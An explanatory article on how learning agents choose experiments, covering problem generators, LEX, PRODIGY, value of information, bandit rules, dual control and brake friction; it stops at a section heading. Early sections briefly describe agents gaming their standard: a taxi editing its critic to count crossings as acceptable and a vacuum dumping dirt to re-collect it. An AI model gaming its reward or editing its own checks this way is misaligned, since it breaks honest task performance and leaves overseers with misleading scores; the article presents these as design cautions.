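# Deliberate exploration: how agents choose experiments that expose their own weaknesses

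## What is a problem generator?

A problem generator is the part of a learning agent that proposes actions or tasks for what the agent can learn from them, rather than for their immediate payoff. The usual textbook example is an automated taxi, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The taxi's problem generator might identify an area of driving that needs improvement and suggest an experiment, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces under different conditions. The experiment earns no fare, so it is worthwhile only if the taxi brakes better afterwards.

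In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as a robot or a program that reads some files and writes others. A learning agent also uses experience to change how it acts. It can do this by waiting for mistakes and adjusting after each one or, if it has a problem generator, by looking for them.

### The four parts of a learning agent

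Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into a performance element, a critic, a learning element and a problem generator.

Suppose the taxi has only ever driven on dry roads, and it comes to a red light in the rain. The performance element, which chooses the taxi's ordinary actions, applies the brake pressure that has always worked, but the car slides over the line and stops in the pedestrian crossing. The critic reports a fault because its fixed standard counts stopping in a crossing as one. The learning element then changes the performance element so that it brakes earlier on a wet road. Without the fourth part, the problem generator, the agent would learn only about one wet road at one speed. The lesson suggests that other surfaces may also differ from dry tarmac, so the problem generator proposes slow trial stops on wet cobbles, packed snow and ice in an empty area.

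The agent needs a critic because sensor readings don't show whether it is doing well. The taxi's instruments record its speed and position, but not whether that position is bad. Similarly, Russell and Norvig note that a chess program may receive the information that it has checkmated its opponent, but it still needs a standard for judging that checkmate is good.

That standard has to sit outside the agent, where the agent cannot adjust it to fit its own behaviour. If a taxi that overruns its stops could edit its standard, it could reclassify pedestrian crossings as acceptable places to stop and score perfectly without driving any better. Worse, the learning element would then use the altered standard for all later learning. Russell and Norvig note that humans do something similar, known as sour grapes, when they fail to get a Nobel Prize and decide that they never wanted one.

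A fixed performance standard can still be the wrong one. *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Similarly, a taxi penalised only for overrunning the line could satisfy its standard by driving everywhere at walking pace, and experiments would then make it better at driving that way.

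An agent can learn some things without the standard. If the taxi brakes with a certain force on a wet road and measures how quickly it slows, it can compare the result with its prediction and correct the prediction. But it needs the standard to learn what is worth doing. Shaken passengers leave no tips, and the taxi can learn from this to drive more gently only if the standard counts a lost tip as a loss. Incoming information that the standard counts as good or bad is called a reward or a penalty. Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger play this role in animals.

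### Exploration and exploitation

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Exploitation means following the policy that currently looks best, and exploration means trying something else to learn from it. On its own, the performance element only exploits, always choosing the best action given what the agent knows.

This would be harmless if its information were right. Suppose the taxi has two ways of braking in the wet. It has used a firm, steady press forty times, with an average stopping distance of 30 metres. It has used a light press followed by a firmer one just once, on a patch of spilled oil, and took 38 metres to stop. The true average for the second method, oil aside, is 25 metres. A taxi that always picks the method with the better record will never use the second method again, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct the record.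 Pure exploitation therefore preserves the error when a method is underrated, but corrects it when a method is overrated. If the taxi had overrated the second method, it would have kept using it, seen poor results and dropped it.

The simplest remedy is undirected exploration. Some small fraction of the time, say one time in twenty, the agent ignores its policy and picks an action at random. This works without knowing where the agent's knowledge is weak, so it can turn up things that nobody thought to look for. But it is slow to explore rare conditions, where the agent most needs experience. If one stop in two hundred happens on wet cobbles, and one stop in twenty is a random trial, the taxi will make one trial on wet cobbles in every four thousand stops. Over the same period it will make about two hundred random stops on other surfaces, mostly on dry tarmac, which it already understands,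 and some of them will be in front of other traffic.

In directed exploration, the agent chooses experiments that target gaps in its knowledge. If the taxi has few records from wet cobbles, or its predictions there have been poor, it drives to some wet cobbles and brakes. The agent can choose when and where to run each test. The weakness is that it must have some representation of its own ignorance, so a taxi with no concept of spilled oil will not plan a test on it.

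Russell and Norvig compare the problem generator's proposals to the work of scientists. In the story they use, Galileo dropped rocks from a tower in Pisa to develop a better theory of how objects move, not because he saw value in dropping rocks for its own sake.

In theory, an agent may not need a separate problem generator. Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality already includes gathering information. A rational agent, for example, looks both ways before crossing a road because looking improves the expected result of crossing. An agent that could calculate the value of each experiment to its later decisions would explore the right amount simply by choosing its actions well. That calculation is usually too hard to do exactly, so designers give the job of proposing experiments to a separate component.

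### Three aims that one brake test can serve

Exploration can serve three aims, which people who write about it often conflate. The first is to learn how the world works, for example how much deceleration a given brake pressure produces on snow. The second is to find out where the agent's behaviour fails, for example whether the taxi, as it now drives, will overrun the line on snow. The third is practice, where the agent repeats a task so that the learning element can improve the agent's performance.

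A single session on a snowy car park can serve all of these aims. The taxi records its deceleration, discovers that its usual braking point is too late, and works out a better one over thirty stops. But an agent can also achieve one aim without the others. A taxi can measure the grip of an icy road precisely without failing at anything. It can also discover that it fails on black ice every time, and practice will not help if the tyres cannot grip. Practice can also continue long after there are no more facts to learn, as it does for a pianist who knows every note of a piece but still cannot play it at speed.

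These aims call for different experiments. An agent that wants to learn about the world picks the trial whose result is least predictable, while one looking for failures picks the conditions most likely to cause them. The best task for practice is one on which the agent can improve, which may be neither the most surprising task nor the one it does worst. The early programs that ran their own experiments already differed in which of these aims they pursued.

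### From the instance selector to LEX

Russell and Norvig call the four-part design classic and trace programs that embody it back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers-learning program, described in 1959. *A Model for Learning Systems* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1977) named six components: the performance element, the critic, the learning element, a "blackboard" (shared memory), a "world model" of fixed assumptions, and the instance selector, which was the precursor of the problem generator.

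In *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues discussed the instance selector more fully. It chooses the examples from which the system learns, and they observed that earlier models had not clearly isolated it. They sorted systems by where the examples are chosen. In the version of Samuel's program that learned from published games, this happened outside the program. A tic-tac-toe program by Popplestone made its own examples. It formed rival hypotheses about what makes a position a winning one, generated positions that would decide between them, and relied on an outside critic to judge those positions. Control engineers had a related idea called "dual control", in which a controller adjusts the input to a machine to steer it and learn about its inner structure at the same time.

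*Models of Learning Systems* also says that a sophisticated selector must respond to the performance element's current abilities and deficiencies, and find or build examples that will improve it. Random exploration does not do this. The article cautions that the environment may not let the system choose its examples at all, which applies to taxis as well as factories.

The program LEX came close to meeting the test. *Learning Problem-Solving Heuristics Through Practice* (Mitchell, Utgoff and colleagues, 1981) describes it as a system that learns to solve integrals of the kind found in a first calculus course. LEX started with the legal moves. It could take a constant outside the integral sign, apply the power rule (the integral of xʳ is xʳ⁺¹/(r+1), unless r is −1), or rewrite f(x)ʳ as f(x) times f(x)ʳ⁻¹. These moves are valid wherever they apply, but at first LEX had no way to tell when a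 valid move was also useful, so it wasted time on long searches. It solved problems for practice, since it had no new facts about calculus to discover.

LEX worked in a cycle of four steps, each with its own module, and the first module was called the "problem generator". Ellman (1987) works through the cycle using the integral of 7x² as an example in *Explanation-Based Learning*, a survey of learning programs from the period.

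1. The problem generator sets the problem, ∫7x² dx.
2. The problem solver searches for an answer. It takes the constant outside to get 7∫x² dx. From there the power rule gives 7x³/3 + c, which is a solution. The search also tries splitting the power, which gives 7∫x·x dx.
3. The critic looks back over the search. The two moves on the path to the solution get the label "useful", and splitting the power, which led away from that path, gets the label "not useful".
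4. The generaliser uses these labels to narrow the conditions under which LEX will make each move in future.

A move off the successful path might have led to a good solution of its own, so the critic can't simply treat it as a mistake. According to Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell's *Learning from Solution Paths* (1982), LEX first had the solver explore the rejected branch, with a limit on effort based on how much the known solution had required.

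The generaliser kept every version of the rule that fit the examples so far, a set Mitchell called a version space. To save room, it stored only the set's boundaries, which were the most specific and the most general versions. It broadened the specific boundary just enough to include each useful example, and narrowed the general boundary just enough to exclude each useless one. If the two boundaries met, the generaliser had learned the rule.

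A simplified example, using a much smaller language than LEX's, shows how a partly learned rule can be used to choose the next problem. Splitting a power did not help with x², but it is the key to ∫sin³x dx, because sin x · sin²x can be rewritten as sin x · (1 − cos²x), which is easy to integrate. Suppose a rule for when to split can specify only the function (sine, any trigonometric function, or any function) and the power (three, any odd number, or any number). All nine possible rules recommend splitting sin³x, but only "any function, any power" recommends splitting x², so that rule is eliminated. The remaining eight differ on most other problems.

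| Next practice problem | Surviving rules that recommend splitting (of 8) |
|---|---|
| ∫sin³x dx | 8 |
| ∫cos³x dx | 5 |
| ∫sin⁵x dx | 5 |
| ∫cos⁵x dx | 3 |
| ∫x³ dx | 2 |
| ∫x² dx | 0 |

LEX would learn nothing about this rule from trying sin³x or x² again, because all the remaining candidate rules give the same answer on those problems. Trying cos³x will eliminate at least three candidates whether or not splitting works. Splitting does work, by the same trick as before, which eliminates the three rules that mention only sine and leaves five. Next the generator might pose x³. The power rule solves it in one move, so splitting is a detour, and this eliminates the two remaining rules that cover "any function". After these two problems, LEX would know that the move is for trigonometric functions and would have only the power left to determine.

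According to Carbonell and Gil's *Learning by Experimentation* (1987), LEX set problems mainly by composing the one that would shrink the version space the most. LEX also used the disagreement among rules when solving problems. Sleeman and colleagues explain that the solver could consult a rule LEX was still learning and judge its relevance to the current problem by the proportion of surviving versions that matched.

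LEX's design limited it in two ways. It learned only from completed solutions, so it could not use an informative problem that the solver failed to finish. And, as Ellman points out, the two boundaries close in on the right rule only if the language can express it. Like the taxi with no concept of spilled oil, LEX could aim its practice only at disagreements among rules it could express.

### Experiments after a failure: PRODIGY

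Carbonell and Gil were concerned with an agent's ignorance of how its actions work. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University on PRODIGY, a planner, which is a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. PRODIGY described each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what is true afterwards). If those descriptions are wrong, practice at planning only makes the planner faster at producing plans that fail. PRODIGY ran experiments to correct the descriptions.

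Their worked example is making a telescope mirror. The planner has some glass blanks and some pieces of wood, and four actions: clean, polish, coat with aluminium, and grind into a concave shape. Its first plan is to clean a blank, coat it and then polish it. When it comes to polish, its records list the glass as clean, but the glass is dirty. Coating is the only action it has taken since cleaning the glass, so it adds a new effect to its description of coating, that it leaves the surface dirty. If there had been many possible causes, it would have tested them by binary search, halving the list with each trial.

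The planner cleans the glass and tries again, but the polishing still fails although every known precondition holds, so it needs an experiment. It takes a fresh blank that differs from the failed one only in being dirty and uncoated, cleans it, and polishes it successfully. The only remaining difference is the coating, so the planner records a new precondition that the glass must not already be coated with aluminium. From then on it polishes before coating. It makes a mirror, grinds it to a curve, and finds that the grinding has destroyed both the polish and the coating. It records these two effects, along with a preference for grinding before anything else.

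PRODIGY ran such experiments only when the world contradicted its expectations and the contradiction blocked a plan, not out of what Carbonell and Gil called "idle curiosity". They also wanted each experiment to respect other goals, including the experimenter's safety and the preservation of materials that the rest of the plan would need. This restraint makes sense because a wasted blank means the loss of a piece of glass, whereas a wasted integral uses only a little computing time. But a taxi that experimented only after a plan had failed would not begin to study ice until it had slid on it. PRODIGY's glass was imaginary, since the system had no robot at that stage and a person at the keyboard told it how each action had turned out.

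Gil carried the method further in EXPO, a system built on PRODIGY. *Acquiring Domain Knowledge for Planning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1992) introduces it with the example of a hair dryer that will not start one morning. The owner pushes the plug in firmly, but the dryer still doesn't start. Another appliance works in the same socket. Past experience rules out the day of the week and the hour. But the bathroom light has been on every time the dryer worked, and now it is off. The owner switches on the light, and the dryer starts. The owner has learned that the dryer needs the light to be on, without knowing anything about wiring.

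EXPO automated that sequence. After a failure, it drew up hypotheses, ranked them by past experience, planned how to set up a test, ran it and corrected its knowledge. Gil distinguishes this from the kind of learning LEX did, which makes a planner faster at problems it could already solve given enough time. A planner that lacks a fact cannot make up for it by running longer. Gil tested EXPO on planning tasks with parts of its knowledge removed, and it could recover through repeated experiments with up to half of that knowledge missing.

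## How does an agent work out which experiment is worth making?

PRODIGY and EXPO ran experiments only after a plan had failed, so the failure narrowed what to investigate. An agent that experiments before anything goes wrong has many more experiments to choose from, and each one uses up time, fuel or brake pads that it could have used for ordinary work. It therefore has to estimate what an experiment is worth before it knows the result.

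The usual estimate is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects its later decisions to turn out if it first makes an observation. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, set out the calculation in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The highest fee worth paying is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. The same subtraction works for an ordinary, fallible test, and when the outcomes are costs it looks like this:

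value of information = minₐ E[C(a)] − Eᵣ[ minₐ E[C(a) | r] ]

Here a is an action, C(a) is its cost, r is the result of the test, and E is an average weighted by probability. The term before the minus sign is the expected cost of the best action the agent can choose without the test. To get the other term, the agent finds the best action for each possible result and averages the expected costs of those actions. If we leave out the test's own costs, the difference can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore the result. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the result.

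### A taxi on a road that may be icy

Suppose a taxi estimates that a road is wet with probability 0.7 and icy with probability 0.3. Driving slowly means a loss of 10 on either surface because of the delay. Driving normally means no loss on a wet road and an expected loss of 100 on ice. Without a test, driving normally has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the taxi drives slowly and accepts the loss of 10.

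A perfect test would let the taxi drive normally on the wet road and slowly on the icy one. The taxi would then incur the cost of 10 only when there is ice, which reduces its expected cost to 3, so the test is worth 7. Howard pointed out that no test can be worth more than perfect information. The taxi can therefore reject any test of this road that costs more than 7 for this trip, without looking into how well it works.

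Now suppose the test misses ice one time in ten but never mistakes a wet road for an icy one. The taxi detects ice with probability 0.27 and drives slowly, which adds 2.7 to the expected cost. With probability 0.03 the test misses ice and the taxi drives normally, which adds another 3. The total is 5.7, so the test is worth 4.3 before subtracting its own costs.

Those costs can reverse the answer. If the test takes time worth 1, its net value is 3.3. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a skid when the road is icy, and a skid costs 100, the taxi should subtract a further 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5. The test still pays, with a net value of 1.8. At a 15% chance of a skid the subtraction is 4.5 and the net value is −1.2, so the taxi should skip the test and drive slowly. The break-even point is 11%. (A skid would also reveal the ice, which makes the test very slightly better than these figures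 suggest.)

The example so far covers one trip. If the road will stay in the same condition for several trips, the taxi needs to run the test only once and can use the result every time. The table shows the net value of the test if the taxi uses one speed for all the trips.

| Chance that the test causes a skid on ice | 1 trip | 2 trips | 5 trips | 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 42.0 |
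| 5% | 1.8 | 6.1 | 19.0 | 40.5 |
| 15% | −1.2 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| 50% | −11.7 | −7.4 | 5.5 | 27.0 |

A test with a 15% chance of a skid is worth making if the taxi has two trips ahead of it, but not if it has only one. An agent should therefore experiment more at the start of its working life than near the end, and more on roads it will use again. The table assumes that the taxi still runs after a skid, since a wrecked taxi couldn't make later trips.

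### How much testing to buy

An agent must also decide when to stop testing. James Matheson worked through a case in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (1968). A company is bidding for a contract and is unsure what the work will cost. Its analysts think the cost follows one of two equally likely probability distributions, one averaging about $333,000 and the other about $667,000. The company could build a prototype, which would reveal the exact cost. It could commission a full analysis, which would only establish which distribution is right. Or it could pay $400 to set up a simulation and $350 for each simulated cost, drawn from the correct distribution.

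| What the company buys | Gain in expected profit | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $10,417 | $20,000 | −$9,583 |
| Full analysis | $3,472 | $3,000 | $472 |
| 1 simulated cost | $1,150 | $750 | $400 |
| 3 simulated costs | $2,270 | $1,450 | $820 |
| 4 simulated costs | $2,580 | $1,800 | $780 |

The most informative option loses money. The best choice is three rough samples, because a fourth would cost $350 and add only $310 to expected profit. The same reasoning applies to a taxi making trial stops on snow, which should end the trials when the next one would cost more than it is likely to save.

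These calculations depend on the agent's own probabilities. A taxi that wrongly rules out ice will calculate that a test for ice is worth nothing, so it will never run the test that could correct its mistake.

### The most informative experiment may not be the most useful

An agent often cannot list the decisions that an experiment might improve. A robot exploring a new building doesn't yet know what errands it will run there, but it can still measure how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposed such a measure for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

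The measure uses entropy, a number for how spread out a set of probabilities is. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has three, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

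EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E_y[ H[p(θ | y, ξ)] ]

In this formula, ξ is the design of the experiment, y is its outcome, and θ is whatever the agent wants to know about. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use the formula repeatedly. The agent picks the design with the highest expected gain, runs the experiment, updates its probabilities, and picks again. This usually works better than fixing all the designs in advance, because each choice can use the earlier outcomes.

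LEX's choice of practice problems fits this scheme. In the calculus example, eight candidate rules remained for when to split a power. Posing sin³x yields zero bits, because all eight recommend splitting. Posing cos³x, on which they divide five to three, yields 0.95 bits if the rules are equally likely.

The taxi example shows how information gain and the value of information can differ. The test of the surface is still perfect, but the taxi's initial probability of ice now varies.

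| Probability of ice before the test | Information gain (bits) | Value for one trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 |

Information gain peaks at 50%, where the taxi is most uncertain about the road, but value peaks at 10%, where driving slowly and driving normally both have an expected cost of 10 and the taxi is most uncertain about which to do. At 90% the taxi gains exactly as much information as at 10%, but it would almost certainly drive slowly anyway.

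Some facts change no decision. Suppose the builders of the road used one of eight equally likely asphalt mixes, all with the same grip. Learning which mix they used would provide three bits of information, more than three times the 0.88 bits from the test for ice, but it would be worth nothing to the taxi. Even information about ice can be worthless. Suppose a roadside thermometer would move the taxi's probability of ice from 30% to either 15% or 75%. Driving slowly is the better choice whenever that probability is above 10%, so the taxi would drive slowly after either reading.

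In Howard's original example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much (27/96 against 1/96), because the company can then bid just below it. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate values, so an agent that values its experiments one at a time can undervalue a combination.

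Information gain is still useful to an agent that has to prepare for decisions it can't foresee, and a designer can choose what the information is about. Rainforth and colleagues explain that θ can be the location of a function's highest point, or the predictions the agent will need later, rather than all the unknowns in a model. If the taxi's designer defines θ as "is it safe to drive normally here?", the asphalt question has zero information gain.

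The gain is hard to compute. An agent can easily simulate an outcome, but to score it, the agent needs to know how probable that outcome was across all possible values of θ. In most models, that takes a further set of simulations for each outcome. In the basic method Rainforth and colleagues describe, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary average. They also review newer methods that need less computing, but all of them still depend on the model. Where no accurate model is available, they suggest that a rule of thumb may do better.

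### Two rules for choosing again and again

Many agents face the same choice thousands of times. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. Simple rules can work well here without calculating the full value of each trial.

The taxi described earlier has two ways of braking in the wet. The steady press has stopped it in an average of 30 metres over 40 stops. The two-stage press took 38 metres on its only trial, but its true average is 25.

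An upper confidence bound rule gives each option the benefit of the doubt. The agent adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the highest total. The bonus is

c √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far, n is the number of those that used this option, and c sets how strongly the agent explores. An option that the agent has seldom tried gets a large bonus. For stopping distances, where lower is better, the taxi subtracts the bonus instead.

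With c set to 6 metres, the bonus after 41 stops is 1.8 metres for the steady press and 11.6 for the two-stage press. The optimistic estimates are therefore 28.2 and 26.4 metres, so the taxi tries the two-stage press. If it stops in 25 metres, the two-stage press's average falls to 31.5 metres and its bonus to 8.2. Its optimistic estimate is now 23.3 metres, so the taxi uses it again. After a second 25-metre stop, its average is 29.3 metres, already better than the steady press's average.

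If the two-stage press really were poor, another stop of 38 metres would leave it with an optimistic estimate of 29.8, and the taxi would go back to the steady press for about 70 stops. But the logarithm keeps growing, so the bonus for the two-stage press would slowly rise until the taxi tried it again.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution for the true average of each option. Before each choice, it draws one number at random from each distribution, picks the option with the best number, and then updates that option's distribution with the result. Its chance of picking an option therefore roughly matches the probability, given what it has seen so far, that the option is the best. If stopping distances vary by about 6 metres from one stop to the next, the taxi at first has about a 9% chance of picking the two-stage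 press. That chance rises to about 37% after one stop of 25 metres and about 57% after two.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) points out that an agent using Thompson sampling never takes an action it knows to be second-best purely to learn from it, because each action it takes is the best one under some version of the world it considers possible. Its example is a robot that has to deliver mail in an unfamiliar building. The robot could spend one outing reading the lobby directory, which would deliver no mail but would show where every office is. With Thompson sampling, it would instead try one office after another. If there were 100 equally likely offices, it would go to about 50 wrong ones on average.

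Information-directed sampling, a method devised by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, allows such a detour. For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it would lose compared with the best action and how much information it would gain. It then minimizes the ratio of squared loss to information. Reading the directory takes one outing but gives the robot all the information it needs, so the ratio is low.

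### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best available option. If the taxi never retries the two-stage press, it loses 5 metres at every stop, or 5,000 metres over 1,000 stops. If it picks a method at random one time in twenty, it will eventually discover the better one. But it will also keep choosing the worse method once every forty stops on average, so its regret still grows in proportion to the number of stops.

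A regret bound is a proof that total regret will stay below some limit. For upper confidence bounds with c = √2, two options, and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee is that expected regret after T trials is at most

(8 ln T) / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ

where Δ is the difference between the options' average rewards. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero.

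The guarantee can take many trials to become useful. If Δ is 0.1, the bound after 1,000 trials is about 553, but an agent that chose the worse option every time would have a regret of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing. After a million trials the bound is about 1,106, while the worst possible regret is 100,000. Actual regret is often well below the bound, but an agent limited to 200 practice trials can't rely on the proof.

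The bound also assumes that the options don't change, but tyres change as they wear. And it limits a total, so it doesn't protect against a single disastrous trial.

### When every action is also an experiment

In a bandit problem, an agent faces the same options even after a poor choice, but each action a moving vehicle takes changes its position as well as what it knows. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) warns that exploration bonuses and Thompson sampling don't account for how an action will change the agent's later beliefs. This matters most in a single continuous run, where nobody will return the system to a known state.

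The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum addressed this problem in 1960 and 1961 under the name dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the controller as having to steer and probe at the same time.

The icy road has this structure if the taxi has no separate test for ice but can detect it by making one trip at normal speed. That trip has an expected cost of 30, and every later trip has an expected cost of 3, because the taxi then knows how fast to go. Over three trips the total is 36, compared with 30 for driving slowly throughout. Over four trips it is 39 compared with 40, so the risk on the first trip becomes worth taking. Over ten trips it is 57 compared with 100.

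This also changes the value of a separate test. In the earlier table, the test's value kept growing with the number of trips because the taxi never changed speed. If the taxi can learn by driving, the imperfect test lowers the expected cost of the first trip from 30 to 5.7 and makes no difference after that. For four or more trips, the test is therefore worth 24.3, before subtracting its own costs. A dedicated experiment is worth only what it saves compared with learning the same thing while doing the task. The same kind of calculation applies when a car has to brake on a surface it has never driven on.

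Klenske and Hennig use a small problem to show how a controller can get the balance wrong. A system is at position x, and the controller applies a push u to bring it to zero. The next position is ax + bu plus a random disturbance. The value of b, which determines how strongly the push moves the system, is unknown.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a and x are both 1, the disturbance has a variance of 1, and the controller estimates b as 1 with a variance of 9. The controller's penalty is the square of the next position.

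A certainty-equivalence controller treats its best estimate of b as certain and pushes by −1. The expected cost is 10, compared with 2 for doing nothing, because b could easily be 4 or −2. But the large push also reveals a lot about b, reducing the variance of the estimate from 9 to 0.9. A cautious controller takes its uncertainty into account and chooses the push with the lowest expected cost for the next step. It pushes by only −0.1, which has an expected cost of 1.9 but reduces the variance only to 8.3.

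The more uncertain the cautious controller is, the less it pushes, and it learns less from a smaller push. In the extreme it stops acting and therefore stops learning, however far the system is from its target. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The certainty-equivalent controller avoids this here, but it learns only as a side effect of controlling the system. If the best estimate of b were zero, neither controller would push at all.

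A controller must look at least two steps ahead to probe deliberately. Klenske and Hennig used simulation to estimate the expected two-step cost of different pushes. In the case they plotted, a moderate first push to either side had the lowest expected cost, below that of no push.

### Why exact answers are rare

In principle, dynamic programming solves the dual control problem. The controller works backwards from the last step, finding the best action for every situation it might be in. This is difficult because a situation includes the controller's beliefs, so it has to find the best action for every set of beliefs it might hold.

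The calculation is awkward even for two steps. In Klenske and Hennig's small problem, the best final push depends on what the first push revealed, through a formula with the unknown b in both the numerator and the denominator. The average of the resulting cost has no closed-form expression, and it gets more complicated with each further step.

A computer can instead tabulate the possible beliefs. In the simplest models, two numbers, an average and a variance, describe the belief about one unknown quantity. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) works through an example with one unknown, using a grid of 121 by 81 beliefs and 401 possible inputs, which gives almost four million combinations in each pass. Describing the belief about two unknowns takes five numbers, since the errors in the two estimates may be related, and ten unknowns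 take 65. With 100 levels for each number, the grid for two unknowns would have ten billion points.

Wang and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists for a slightly simplified version of the problem, and that standard methods converge on the optimal cost. Their proof doesn't make the policy easy to compute, but exact solutions exist for a few simple systems.

Engineers therefore use approximations. They may add small deliberate disturbances to the controls, or require a minimum control action so that the controller cannot switch itself off. In 1973 Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published a more ambitious method, which Klenske and Hennig later extended. The controller first plans as if its best estimates were true. It then calculates roughly how future observations would let it correct that plan, and how much its remaining uncertainty would worsen its performance. Finally, it repeats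 both calculations for different immediate actions and chooses the action with the best predicted performance.

### A measured saving in 2026

Approximations that need less computation can also work in very large systems. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested one at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison is a label, and labels from people are expensive. Choosing an experiment here means choosing which pair of answers is most worth comparing.

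The team used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension. For each prompt, the system generated 16 candidate answers and chose two to compare, using a reward model with 100 small add-on networks that each started from different random values. They all learned from the same labels, so their predictions tended to be similar where there was plenty of data and to differ where there was little. The spread of their predictions measured epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove. The system picked the pair for which the 100 predictions varied most.

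One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a preference between them would tell the system almost nothing about which judgement is right. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". LEX chose its calculus problems in much the same way. All 16 candidates came from the current language model, so the comparisons also stayed close to answers it might really give, and the system was less likely to use labels on answers it would be unlikely to give.

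This system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a conventional one trained on 200,000. Performance here means how often each system's answers beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on choosing comparisons had reported cutting the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

Directed exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional system collected all its labels on answers from the original model before any training. The new system updated both models after every 64 labels, so each new batch compared answers from an improved model. It also included a small adjustment to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing partway through. The fairest test of directed exploration is the comparison with a third system, which had the same frequent updates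 and adjustment but chose two of the 16 answers at random. The directed system did better than this one too, but the team quantified the saving only against the conventional system.

The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human choices. The simulator could label hundreds of thousands of comparisons under identical conditions, though real people may be less consistent. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels. They got that figure by extending the conventional system's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

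## How can a vehicle test its brakes on an unfamiliar surface?

The icy-road calculations assumed that the taxi already had a test for ice. Such a test is difficult to build because a tyre's maximum grip can be measured only when the tyre is gripping nearly that hard.

### Slip, grip and stopping distance

When a wheel rolls freely, its tread moves around the axle at the same speed as the car. Braking slows the tread, and the difference between the two speeds, as a fraction of the car's speed, is the wheel slip. If the car is moving at 50 km/h and the tread at 45, the slip is 10%. A locked wheel has a slip of 100%. Some slip is unavoidable during braking because the rubber has to deform against the road before it can exert a braking force.

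As the driver presses harder on the pedal, slip and braking force at first rise together, almost in proportion. The force then levels off and peaks, typically at a slip of around 10% or less. Beyond the peak, pressing harder reduces the braking force, and the wheel soon locks. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by easing the pressure whenever a wheel is about to lock.

Engineers often describe the curve with an equation known as the Magic Formula, which they fit to measurements:

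f = D sin[ C arctan( Bs − E(Bs − arctan Bs) ) ]

Here s is the slip and f is the braking force divided by the load on the tyre. B controls how steeply the curve starts, and C and E control its shape. D is the height of the peak, which is the friction coefficient, usually written μ. If μ is 0.8, a tyre carrying 4,000 newtons can produce at most 3,200 newtons of braking force.

The friction coefficient determines how quickly a car can stop. If all four tyres work at their peak, the braking force is μmg, where m is the car's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The brakes have to remove the car's energy of motion, ½mv², over the stopping distance d, so μmgd = ½mv². The mass cancels, which leaves

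d = v² / (2μg)

| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed from which the car can stop in 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 m | 64 km/h |
| 0.5 | 20 m | 50 km/h |
| 0.2 | 49 m | 32 km/h |
| 0.1 | 98 m | 23 km/h |

These figures are for a level road and leave out the time before the brakes take hold. Dry asphalt is usually near the top of the table and ice near the bottom.

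Suppose an automatic emergency brake uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, and so starts braking only 12 metres from an obstacle. If the true value is 0.2, the car will hit the obstacle at 43 km/h. Underestimating grip is also a problem, because drivers lose trust in the system and may switch it off, as Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*.

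### Why gentle driving hides the limit

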